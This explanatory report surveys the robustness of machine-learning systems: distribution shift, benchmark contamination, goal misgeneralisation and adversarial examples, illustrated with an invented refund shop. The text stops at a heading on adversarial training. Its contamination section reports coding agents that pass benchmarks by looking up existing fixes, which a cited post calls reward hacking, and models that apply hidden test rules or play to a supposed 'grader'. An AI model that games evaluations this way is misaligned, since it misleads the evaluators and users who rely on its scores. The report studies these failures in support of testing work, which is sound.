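# Robustness of learned systems and of the code they write: changed data, adversaries, and hardware and software faults

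## What is being tested, and what can disturb it

Robustness is the extent to which a system keeps its performance when something disturbs it. A learned system, such as a spam filter, a program that grades X-rays or a chatbot, gets its behaviour mainly from parameters fitted to data. The term also covers the software and hardware that run the system. A learned system can score well on the data its makers collected and still fail in use, because the data may change, someone may choose an input to make it fail, or the chip or code it runs on may be defective. Many learned systems now also write computer programs, so a tester has to examine both the system and the programs it writes.

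### How a learned system arrives at an answer

The core of a learned system is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. Training sets their values. A training algorithm feeds the model examples, compares each output with the right answer, expresses the gap as a single number (the loss) and repeatedly shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nobody writes down the rules that result. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that testers therefore lose an advantage of ordinary software, whose explicit instructions a person can read and patch. A learned model rarely gets every test case right, and no short patch will make it free of errors.

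Developers therefore judge a model by its results on examples. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) describe the usual routine in *Beyond generalization*. Developers fit the parameters on one part of their data, choose the training settings on another, and hold back a third, the test data, to estimate how large the model's errors will be. Once deployed, the model receives live data that often nobody has looked at first. The test score reliably predicts performance in deployment only while the new data resemble the old.

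A language model is a learned model of text. Its software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until it picks an end marker. The model writes program code the same way. Because the choice of token usually involves chance, the same request can produce different answers or programs on different runs. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers refine the model for particular tasks in a stage called post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article about the international expert report of that name, describes post-training as an increasingly important source of new abilities.

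From here on, this report uses the invented example of an online shop that pays a refund if the goods come back within 30 days of delivery and refuses it otherwise. At first, a language model reads each customer's message and the order record, and decides the case itself. Later, the shop asks the same model to write a program that decides the cases.

### Four disturbances

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a model that learns from the patients of a few hospitals and is then used in many. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during development, but in Thai clinics could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. That failure was visible, but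 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worry more about silent failures, such as a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings, does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its mistakes. The shop could face distribution shift if it opened in a second country, where customers write in another language and many orders are gifts.

An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses to make the system fail. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a research post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) show an image classifier that recognises a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to the value of each pixel, which a person cannot see, it classifies the image as a race car with the same confidence. Similarly, a customer of the shop might look for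 a phrasing that gets a refund on day 50. Hornischer counts such attacks as synthetic distribution shifts, and formally they are, since the inputs no longer follow the old distribution. For a tester, they still differ greatly from a shift such as the arrival of customers from a new country, because an attacker deliberately targets the model's weak points.

A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance in the machine. Suppose the order record stores the number of days since delivery, 12, as the binary number 001100. If a stray particle flips the leading bit, the number becomes 101100, which is 44, and the system refuses a customer who is well inside the limit. Engineers call such an error silent data corruption when the hardware does not report it.

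A software fault is a defect in code. The shop's order system might read the delivery date 04/05 as 5 April when it means 4 May. This adds 29 days to the time since delivery, so a customer who returns a kettle on day 10 appears to be on day 39. The model's parameters play no part in this error. For this reason, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stress that a model never goes into service alone, and that the system under test also includes data, software, tools, memory and human oversight.

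### From fault to error to failure

In each of these cases the customer may see the same symptom, a wrong decision. To distinguish the symptom from its cause, engineers use terms set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from what is correct. An error is the part of the system's total state, including its computation, stored information and physical condition, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

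The date defect shows how a fault can lead to an error and then a failure. The fault is the line of code that reads day and month in the wrong order. For a delivery on 5 May it stays dormant, since 05/05 gives the same date either way. For a delivery on 4 May it becomes active and produces an error, a wrong date in memory. The error spreads to the count of days, and a failure occurs when the shop sends the refusal. According to Avizienis and colleagues, an error can be stopped before it causes a failure by redundancy in the system, such as an employee who checks every refusal, or by luck in the system's behaviour, such as the program overwriting the wrong value before using it. A test that checks only the final answers will miss faults that stayed dormant and errors that were stopped before they caused a failure.

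The chain also repeats from one component to the next. When the date reader outputs a wrong date, its failure becomes an external fault for the model that receives the date.

Learned models fit this scheme less neatly. If the model misjudges messages from the new country, no line of code is wrong. Avizienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it in. On this view, the vulnerability is in the model's parameters, and the unfamiliar or hostile message activates it. That is workable, but someone repairing the model has no particular place to look. It is also harder to decide what counts as a failure. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, the statement of what the system should do, but learned systems often have no specification beyond what their training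 examples imply. Even a written specification may be faulty. Avizienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system complies with its specification but still does not do what it is for, and they concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable".

### What a claim of robustness has to name

"The refund system is robust" says nothing that anyone could check. Avizienis and colleagues already tied the word to a system's reaction to "a specific class of faults". Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, split the matter into robustness of what and robustness to what. Freiesleben and Grote go furthest and ask for four items, which they call target, modifier, domain and tolerance. The target is what should stay stable, the modifier is what changes, the domain is how far it may change, and the tolerance is how much loss is acceptable. In symbols, a target $T$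 is robust to a modifier $M$ if

$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in the domain,}$$

where $do(M=m)$ means setting the modifier to the value $m$, $d$ measures how far the target then moves, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. A claim of this form about the shop would be: the share of correct refund decisions falls by no more than one percentage point when customers' messages contain up to three typing errors. Somebody can go and test that. It also leaves plenty open, since it makes no promise about four typing errors, or about a date defect.

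The choice of target should depend on which mistakes matter most in the system's use. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a filter that keeps harmful videos from children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter's makers will accept losing some harmless videos so long as nothing harmful gets through, while a shop may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves. The refund system could keep its overall accuracy at 95% under some disturbance while its mistakes shifted from overpaying to refusing people who are owed money, and a tester who had chosen accuracy as the target would report no change.

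The law has not settled these choices. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, but Tamponi and colleagues find that it names no parameters, metrics or thresholds. The technical standards that should supply them were still in preparation when Tamponi and colleagues wrote. Pan and colleagues, who come from reliability engineering, say that a claim needs documented evidence as well as a definition of failure and a range of operating conditions. The evidence applies only to one exact configuration, so if the shop changes the prompt, the model or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

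The same form of claim covers disturbances inside the machine. *Machine Learning Testing (2019)*, a survey of the field, defines robustness as the difference in a system's correctness before and after a perturbation of any of its components, including the data, the learning program and the software framework. A perturbation here is a small, defined change, which a tester can apply to a stored number as well as to a sentence.

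### Average case and worst case

Two testers can agree on all of this and still get opposite results, because one averages over the possible changes and the other looks for the most damaging one. Write $h$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer, $\ell$ for the loss and $D$ for the distribution that inputs and answers come from. The average-case measure is the expected loss:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(h(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

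To study distribution shift, a tester replaces $D$ with the new distribution and computes the same quantity again. The worst-case measure needs one more ingredient, a set $\Delta$ of changes $\delta$ that the tester allows:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\,\Big]$$

For each input, this formula takes the largest loss that any allowed change can cause, then averages these losses over inputs. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) compare this worst-case approach with ordinary average-case training and look for an approach between them.

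Suppose a model decides wrongly on ten of 1,000 rewordings of a refund message, all of which keep its meaning. With a loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the average loss over the rewordings is 0.01, while the worst-case loss is 1. Robey and colleagues propose a middle way, in which the tester sets a tolerated share $\rho$ of changes and counts the message as a failure only if the model errs on more than that share. At $\rho = 0.02$ the message passes, and at $\rho = 0.005$ it fails. They want a middle way because training against the worst case tends to lower performance on undisturbed data. That is a fair argument when chance picks the rewording, but not when a customer can try phrasings until one of the ten comes up.

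The worst case is also much harder to measure. Testers usually can't try every change in $\Delta$, so they search for bad ones, and a search that finds none may simply have been a poor search. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. The worst case also matters when there is no attacker. The same group tested software agents that navigated 3D mazes as well as people did on average. Random testing almost never found a maze where an agent was likely to fail, but a deliberate search found some, and they were surprisingly simple.

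AI safety researchers took up these questions in roughly this order. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed distribution shift among five practical research problems and treated it as a source of accidents. They wanted a system to often perform well on the new distribution and to detect when it is performing badly. They wrote that most machine learning systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", because good performance is assured only if training and test data have the same distribution. They mentioned attacks as a related problem for others to pursue. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues grouped distribution shift and attacks under robustness, which covered rare and extreme events as well as adversaries. They also urged researchers to focus less on tiny, invisible changes as the set $\Delta$, because someone disguising malware only needs the detector to miss it and doesn't have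 to keep it looking like any particular harmless file. Neither the 2016 list nor the 2021 robustness heading includes faulty hardware. Work on it developed in computer engineering, in the tradition of Avizienis and colleagues.

### When the model writes the program

In its second step, the shop has the model write a program, which then decides every case without the model. *Compiled AI (2026)* describes a real system that works this way. A language model generates code once, the code passes through a series of checks, and business transactions then run on it. Without using the model at run time, the system completed 96% of the tasks in which every step was structured. After about 17 transactions, it became cheaper than calling the model each time.

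Robustness can now be tested at two layers. At the first layer, the input is the shop's coding request and the output is a program. The tester checks whether the model still writes a correct program when the shop rewords its request, asks for an unfamiliar programming language, or passes along a document in which somebody has planted misleading text. At the second layer, the input is a customer's order record and the output is a decision. The tester checks how the program handles a return on exactly day 30, an order with no delivery date, or a number with a flipped bit. The program has no training data from which its inputs could shift, so a shift here means a departure from the cases covered by the coding request or by the model's assumptions.

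A failure in one layer can become a fault in the next. Avizienis and colleagues note that faulty development tools can introduce faults into a system, and a model that writes code is a development tool. Suppose it writes `days < 30` where a shop's returns rule requires `days <= 30`. The model has failed, and the program now contains a fault that stays dormant until someone returns a parcel on day 30.

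*Metadata-Driven AI (2026)*, which proposes a similar design for data analysis, argues for moving decisions into code because an analyst can read, test and correct a program. It adds that a validated program runs deterministically, so any remaining error is a programming error that someone can find and fix. This is a real advantage over a model that may answer differently on each run, but the program will also turn away every customer who comes on day 30 until somebody thinks to test that day. In the design of *Compiled AI*, a program may still call the model for a narrow step that requires understanding language, such as extracting facts from a clinical note. If the shop's program calls the model to find the reason for a return in a customer's message, the phrasing of that message can again change the decision.

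Good results at one layer do not guarantee good results at the other. The shop could word its coding request ten ways and receive ten identical programs, each with the faulty check `days < 30`. It could also receive ten very different programs that all decide every case correctly.

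## Testing on data that differ from the training data

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, notes that developers almost always draw test data from the same collection as the training data. To learn how well a model will work in a new country, hospital or year, a tester needs other data, and must first decide how they should differ from the training data. Classifying the possible differences by which probabilities change helps with that decision.

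### Which probabilities change

Let $p$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ the distribution of the live data. As before, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the right answer. A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the first three types of shift below differ in which factor changes from $p$ to $q$. In the last row, $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$, and $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are that group's shares of the training data and the live data.

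| Type | Probability statement | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $q(x)\neq p(x)$, $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$ | More customers send short messages from their phones; the refund rule stays the same |
| Label shift | $q(y)\neq p(y)$, $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$ | After Christmas more parcels come back too late, but late returns look as they always did |
| Concept shift | $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$ | The shop cuts its limit from 30 days to 14, so a return on day 20 has a new right answer |
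| Subpopulation shift | $p=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, $q=\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, $\beta\neq\alpha$ | Customers abroad grow from 5% to 40% of cases |

The types of shift overlap, and a real shift often mixes several. They are worth separating because they allow different corrections. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that unlabelled new data alone are not enough to work out how to correct a model, and that one must also assume something about the data stayed the same.

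Under covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, and a developer can make the old examples stand in for the new ones by weighting them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\Big]$$

If short messages made up 10% of the training data and now make up 30% of live messages, each short example gets a weight of 3 and each long one a weight of about 0.78. The formula fails where $p(x)=0$. For example, if the shop never collected a message in Portuguese, it has no Portuguese examples to weight more heavily.

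Under label shift the weight is $q(y)/p(y)$, which is harder to obtain because nobody has yet labelled the new cases. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model whose training data contain 0.1% ill patients and which, one January, predicts pneumonia in 5%. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, the model's rates of hits and false alarms also stay the same, and the clinic can use them to estimate the true rate of illness. For example, if a simpler model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 26% of this week's patients, the ill share $r$ satisfies $0.9r+0.1(1-r)=0.26$, so $r$ is 20%. With more classes, the list of weights is estimated as $\hat w=\hat C^{-1}\hat\mu$, where $\hat C$ holds the share of held-out training cases with each combination of prediction and true class, and $\hat\mu$ holds the share of each prediction in the new data. The method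 needs training examples of every class and a model whose predictions separate the classes. If a new strain looks different on X-rays, the equation can still be solved, but the resulting estimate is wrong.

Reweighting the old examples doesn't correct for concept shift, because their labels are now wrong. The shop has to label new cases or write the new limit into the model's instructions.

Even correct importance weights are safer for correcting a test score than for retraining a model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training, but that their effect fades as training continues if the network can fit all its training examples. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed this to the usual loss functions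 rather than network size, and restored the effect by using losses whose tails fall off more slowly.

### The average and the worst group

Suppose the refund model decides 98% of domestic cases correctly (group A) and 70% of foreign ones (group B). Its overall accuracy when B makes up 5% of cases, and then 40%, is

$$0.95\times 98\%+0.05\times 70\%=96.6\%,\qquad 0.60\times 98\%+0.40\times 70\%=86.8\%.$$

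The model and its accuracy on each group are the same in both cases. A tester who knew the future shares could have predicted the 86.8% from the first test, but that wouldn't have helped the customers abroad, who get a wrong decision 30% of the time under either mix. Testers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups, which is 70% in both cases. The average can't fall below this under any mix of A and B, but it could if the data included a group C that the tester left out.

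Improving the worst group is harder than measuring it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split an input into core features, which determine the answer, and attributes $a$, which should not matter, such as the customer's language. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

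The first factor is sound evidence. The second can mislead a model if, for example, most French messages in the training data ended in refusal (a spurious correlation) or there were few French messages at all (attribute imbalance). The third can mislead it if refusals were rare (class imbalance). If an attribute never appears in training, only the core features can help. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that the methods helped with some of these shifts but not others. When they had no group labels, choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well. They also found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of cases given a label for which that label is correct), so a tester who reports only worst-group accuracy may miss the loss.

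### Three studies of image models and beyond

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same public test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores were inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets with the original methods. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they took pictures from the same website and a similar period, hired online workers, gave them the original instructions and kept 10,000 images. They also built a smaller test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images.

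Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed, and on ImageNet the line $\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%$ described the relation well. If tuning to the original test set had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because they had been through the most tuning, but models with higher scores lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Accuracy therefore varied by about ten points with how strictly the candidate images were filtered, a choice that most users of a benchmark never hear about.

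Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets whose shifts arise in real use. Some hold out whole domains, such as a hospital, while others compare groups within the data. These are five of their results for ordinary training:

| Task | Shift | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Toxic online comments (accuracy) | Average against worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
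| Wheat heads in photographs (accuracy) | New regions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs (macro F1 score) | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Code completion, method and class names (accuracy) | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Part of such a gap may come from the new data being harder in themselves. North American wheat, for instance, might be harder to count than European wheat because it grows more densely. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend testing two models on the same new-region images, one trained only on the old regions and the other on a mixture of old and new. They did this for the wheat, so its 13.7-point gap measures the effect of the shift more cleanly than the 22.9-point gap for the tissue slides, where the two scores come from different hospitals. The ten gaps are not typical of all shifts, because the team chose datasets with large drops and set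 aside others where a real shift did little harm. On most tasks, special training methods did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes did much worse, although one that minimises the loss of the worst group raised the comment model's worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether a model's ordinary test score predicts its score on shifted data. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted the two scores against each other on rescaled axes. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line, which explained 99.6% of the variance for the re-collected ImageNet and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years. Models with higher ordinary scores still lost accuracy under these shifts, but they remained more accurate than the others. The pattern failed for the tissue slides, where models with 95% accuracy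 at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. It also failed for some artificial disturbances, such as random noise in the pixels. Because a tester can't tell beforehand whether the pattern will hold, a better ordinary score is a reason to expect a better shifted score but doesn't replace testing on the shifted data.

### Different failures behind a low score

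A drop in accuracy may have several causes, which need different repairs. Sometimes the new inputs are harder, as in the ImageNet study. In other cases the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The shortcut worked on the model's own test data, so more data of the same kind would only have strengthened it. In use, the model should see the lesion before a doctor has marked it. Testers can look for shortcuts by changing only one feature that should not matter, for example by giving the refund model the same order twice with only the country changed.

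D'Amour and colleagues studied a failure they call underspecification, in which many different parameter settings can fit the training data and perform on the ordinary test equally well. They trained the same image network 50 times, changing only the random starting values. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random start of the last training stage, diverged more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. In language models, the starting values affected how strongly answers on a sentence-comparison task followed gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation with real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while accuracy on the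 task varied little.

This result and that of Miller and colleagues seem to conflict because they cover different ranges of ordinary scores. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, and over that range the ordinary score predicts a good deal about performance on changed data. The 50 networks all had the same ordinary score, so it could not rank them. A developer choosing among finalists that differ by a tenth of a point can't rely on the ordinary score to rank them either.

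A system can also remain capable on new data but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. It received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

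Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The agent's reward in the new setting is low, and its behaviour is more probable under a model of agents pursuing some reward than under a model of undirected policies, so that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ for the observed path $\tau$. An agent that falls into the first pit it reaches meets only the first condition. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than this kind of failure, because a capable agent can do more damage.

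In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze with cheese in one corner, where the agent kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned the intended goal by continuing to train in the changed levels without receiving any reward there. All these repairs require someone to have thought of changing the location of the coin or cheese.

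### Running the test, and watching after release

The studies together suggest a procedure for a system whose future inputs will differ from its past ones.

1. Decide what is likely to change, and split the data there. For time, train on older cases and test on newer ones, as the satellite task in WILDS does with images from 2002–2013 and 2016–2018. For place or source, hold out whole hospitals or whole code repositories, because a random split puts near-identical cases on both sides.
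2. Set aside a second shifted dataset for tuning, as Koh and colleagues did, so that nobody tunes on the final test.
3. If the budget allows, train several copies with different random starts and report the spread.
4. Report every group's result with its number of cases. If 5% of 1,000 test cases come from abroad, the 70% rests on 50 cases and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.
5. After release, compare live inputs and outputs with those in the test, and have people check a random sample of decisions.

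Software can do the comparison in the last step. Lipton and colleagues give a convenient version that compares how often the model gives each answer now with how often it did before, instead of comparing X-rays. Under label shift, and with a reasonably good model, those frequencies change exactly when the true frequencies do. Outside that assumption, the detector can miss important changes. If the shop cuts its refund limit to 14 days and customers write as before, neither the inputs nor the model's answers change, and the model keeps paying refunds that the shop no longer owes. The detector can also miss new errors that cancel out, because the totals don't change if wrongful refusals and wrongful payments rise by the same amount.

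An alarm that detects unfamiliar input does not measure the harm that follows. Lohn objects that a detector can report such input but gives little information about how the model will then behave. In his experiments, accuracy fell gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, so there was no obvious point at which an alarm should sound. In the datasets that Koh and colleagues set aside, real shifts hardly reduced performance. The procedure should therefore include the random sample of checked decisions, although it costs more than the software.

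### Language models and agents

Outsiders rarely know what text a current language model was trained on, so it is often unclear what counts as a shift. Researchers therefore build test situations that are unlikely to appear in the training data. The question is harder still for agents, which are models that act through software tools or a robot's body over many steps. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) distinguishes changes in the user's request (the mildest is a rephrased prompt), the available tools, the tools' output, and the whole subject area. An agent that misreads a request carries the mistake into every later step, unlike an image classifier, whose mistake on one picture does not affect the next.

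Training an agent in one environment helps it only a little in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, then moved them to environments with different background knowledge and possible actions. They gained 3.32 and 3.44 points on average, much less than in familiar environments, and sometimes got worse. These models are small by present standards, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about the best agents. In robotics, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) criticises the original LIBERO, a widely used test, for closely resembling its own training data. The new version adds tests where conditions differ from training at the outset and others where they change while the robot is working.

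### When the test is in the training data

Test data can also be too similar to the training data. In benchmark leakage, also called contamination, a model has seen test questions or answers in training, so its score partly measures recall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways this happens: copies of the test files in web data, blog posts and teaching material that discuss the questions, practice sets that imitate them, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Filters that search for exact copies miss paraphrases and translations.

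*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found leaked test questions in four openly available base models (models before post-training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out further test questions, with the official answers, that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelt word in one official solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recomputed the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, from first place among the four to last, while DeepSeek lost 1.5 points. This penalty is harsh because a model may be able to solve a question it has also seen, but the strict matching also misses paraphrased leaks.

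Closed models show similar signs of having seen benchmark questions in training. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of questions that nobody could infer from the remaining text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recovered the hidden parts far more often in existing benchmarks than in newly written questions.

The leaking of test tasks into training data has most visibly affected tests of coding agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real defects from public software projects, and an agent passes a task if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or the wording of some tasks, Gemini in one case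 from the task's number alone. OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly hidden tests that rejected correct repairs. A model that remembers the original repair can pass such a test even when it rejects a better programmer's correct repair. Passing the hidden tests also does not establish that a project's maintainers would accept the repair, and METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, warns that taking the scores at face value can lead readers to overestimate how useful agents are.

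OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but an agent can also find the answer during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the existing fix. Scores dropped sharply once Cursor blocked access to the internet and the projects' history.

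DeepSWE tries to avoid both leaks. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are newly written, never enter the public projects, and run without internet access. Even so, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found large drops in score on MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Developers may have tuned their models to the published tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder, which was the explanation for ImageNet, and two scores per model aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

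The content of an agent's reasoning gives better evidence. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks contain similar ranges, so the model may have guessed them. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the result of an earlier audit described in the same paper, in which Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it.

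*Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biotechnology company LatchBio, reports a related habit in the previous model. LatchBio's staff read through records of 2,544 runs and found that Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader", even in tasks that had none. Satisfying a grader and doing the job may have coincided in training, as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. However, this finding concerns what the model wrote while reasoning. To show that the model had learned the wrong goal, a tester would need a task in which pleasing the supposed grader and helping the user require different actions.

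## Testing against someone who chooses the inputs

An attacker, unlike a new hospital or camera, looks for a model's weak points. A tester has to look for them too, and must first decide what kind of attacker to imitate. Security engineers describe that attacker in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change.

### The threat model and robust accuracy

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute how a change to any input changes the output. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that this attacker also knows every detail of the defence except the random numbers it draws while running. An attacker with black-box access, like the shop's customers, can only send inputs and see the answers.

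The set $\Delta$ in the worst-case formula contains the changes the attacker may make. For pictures, researchers usually limit the size of the change. Two measures of size are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The shop's customer can change every word of a message but not the order record. Other attackers can add to the training data or flip bits in the machine's memory.

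The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For example, a customer asking for a refund on day 50 needs one particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a defender who rules out only those has shown less robustness than one who rules out untargeted attacks.

Given a threat model, a tester can define robust accuracy as the share of cases that the model gets right under every allowed change:

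$$\text{robust accuracy}=P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,h(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\,\big]$$

Testers can rarely compute robust accuracy exactly, so they bound it. If a search finds wrong answers for 40% of the test cases, robust accuracy on the test set is at most 60%. If a proof rules out wrong answers for 35% of the cases, robust accuracy is at least 35%. Many published figures come from a search alone, so they are upper bounds.

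### Why a chosen change beats a random one

Take a model that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes if the total is positive. Every weight has size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. Changing one input moves the total by only 0.0002. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, however, all 10,000 effects point the same way:

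$$\sum_i w_i\delta_i=0.01\times 0.02\times 10{,}000=2$$

With random signs most of the effects cancel. Their sum averages zero and has a typical size (standard deviation) of

$$0.01\times 0.02\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.02.$$

A random change would do the same damage only if its effect were 100 standard deviations from the average, so random testing will never find it. The gap widens with the number of inputs $n$, because the effect of the chosen change grows with $n$ and that of a random one grows with $\sqrt n$.

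*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs because they behave almost linearly. In experiments with handwritten digits, a network misread 89.4% of the altered pictures. Adding random noise to the training pictures hardly helped; the error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on deliberately altered pictures cut the error rate to 17.9%.

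Real networks are not linear, but an attacker with the parameters can still find a harmful direction. Training computes how the loss responds to each parameter, and the attacker can use the same calculus to compute how it responds to each pixel. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts an assumption behind the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. The sum above still shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one, though it doesn't establish why a particular network fails.

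### Adversarial training

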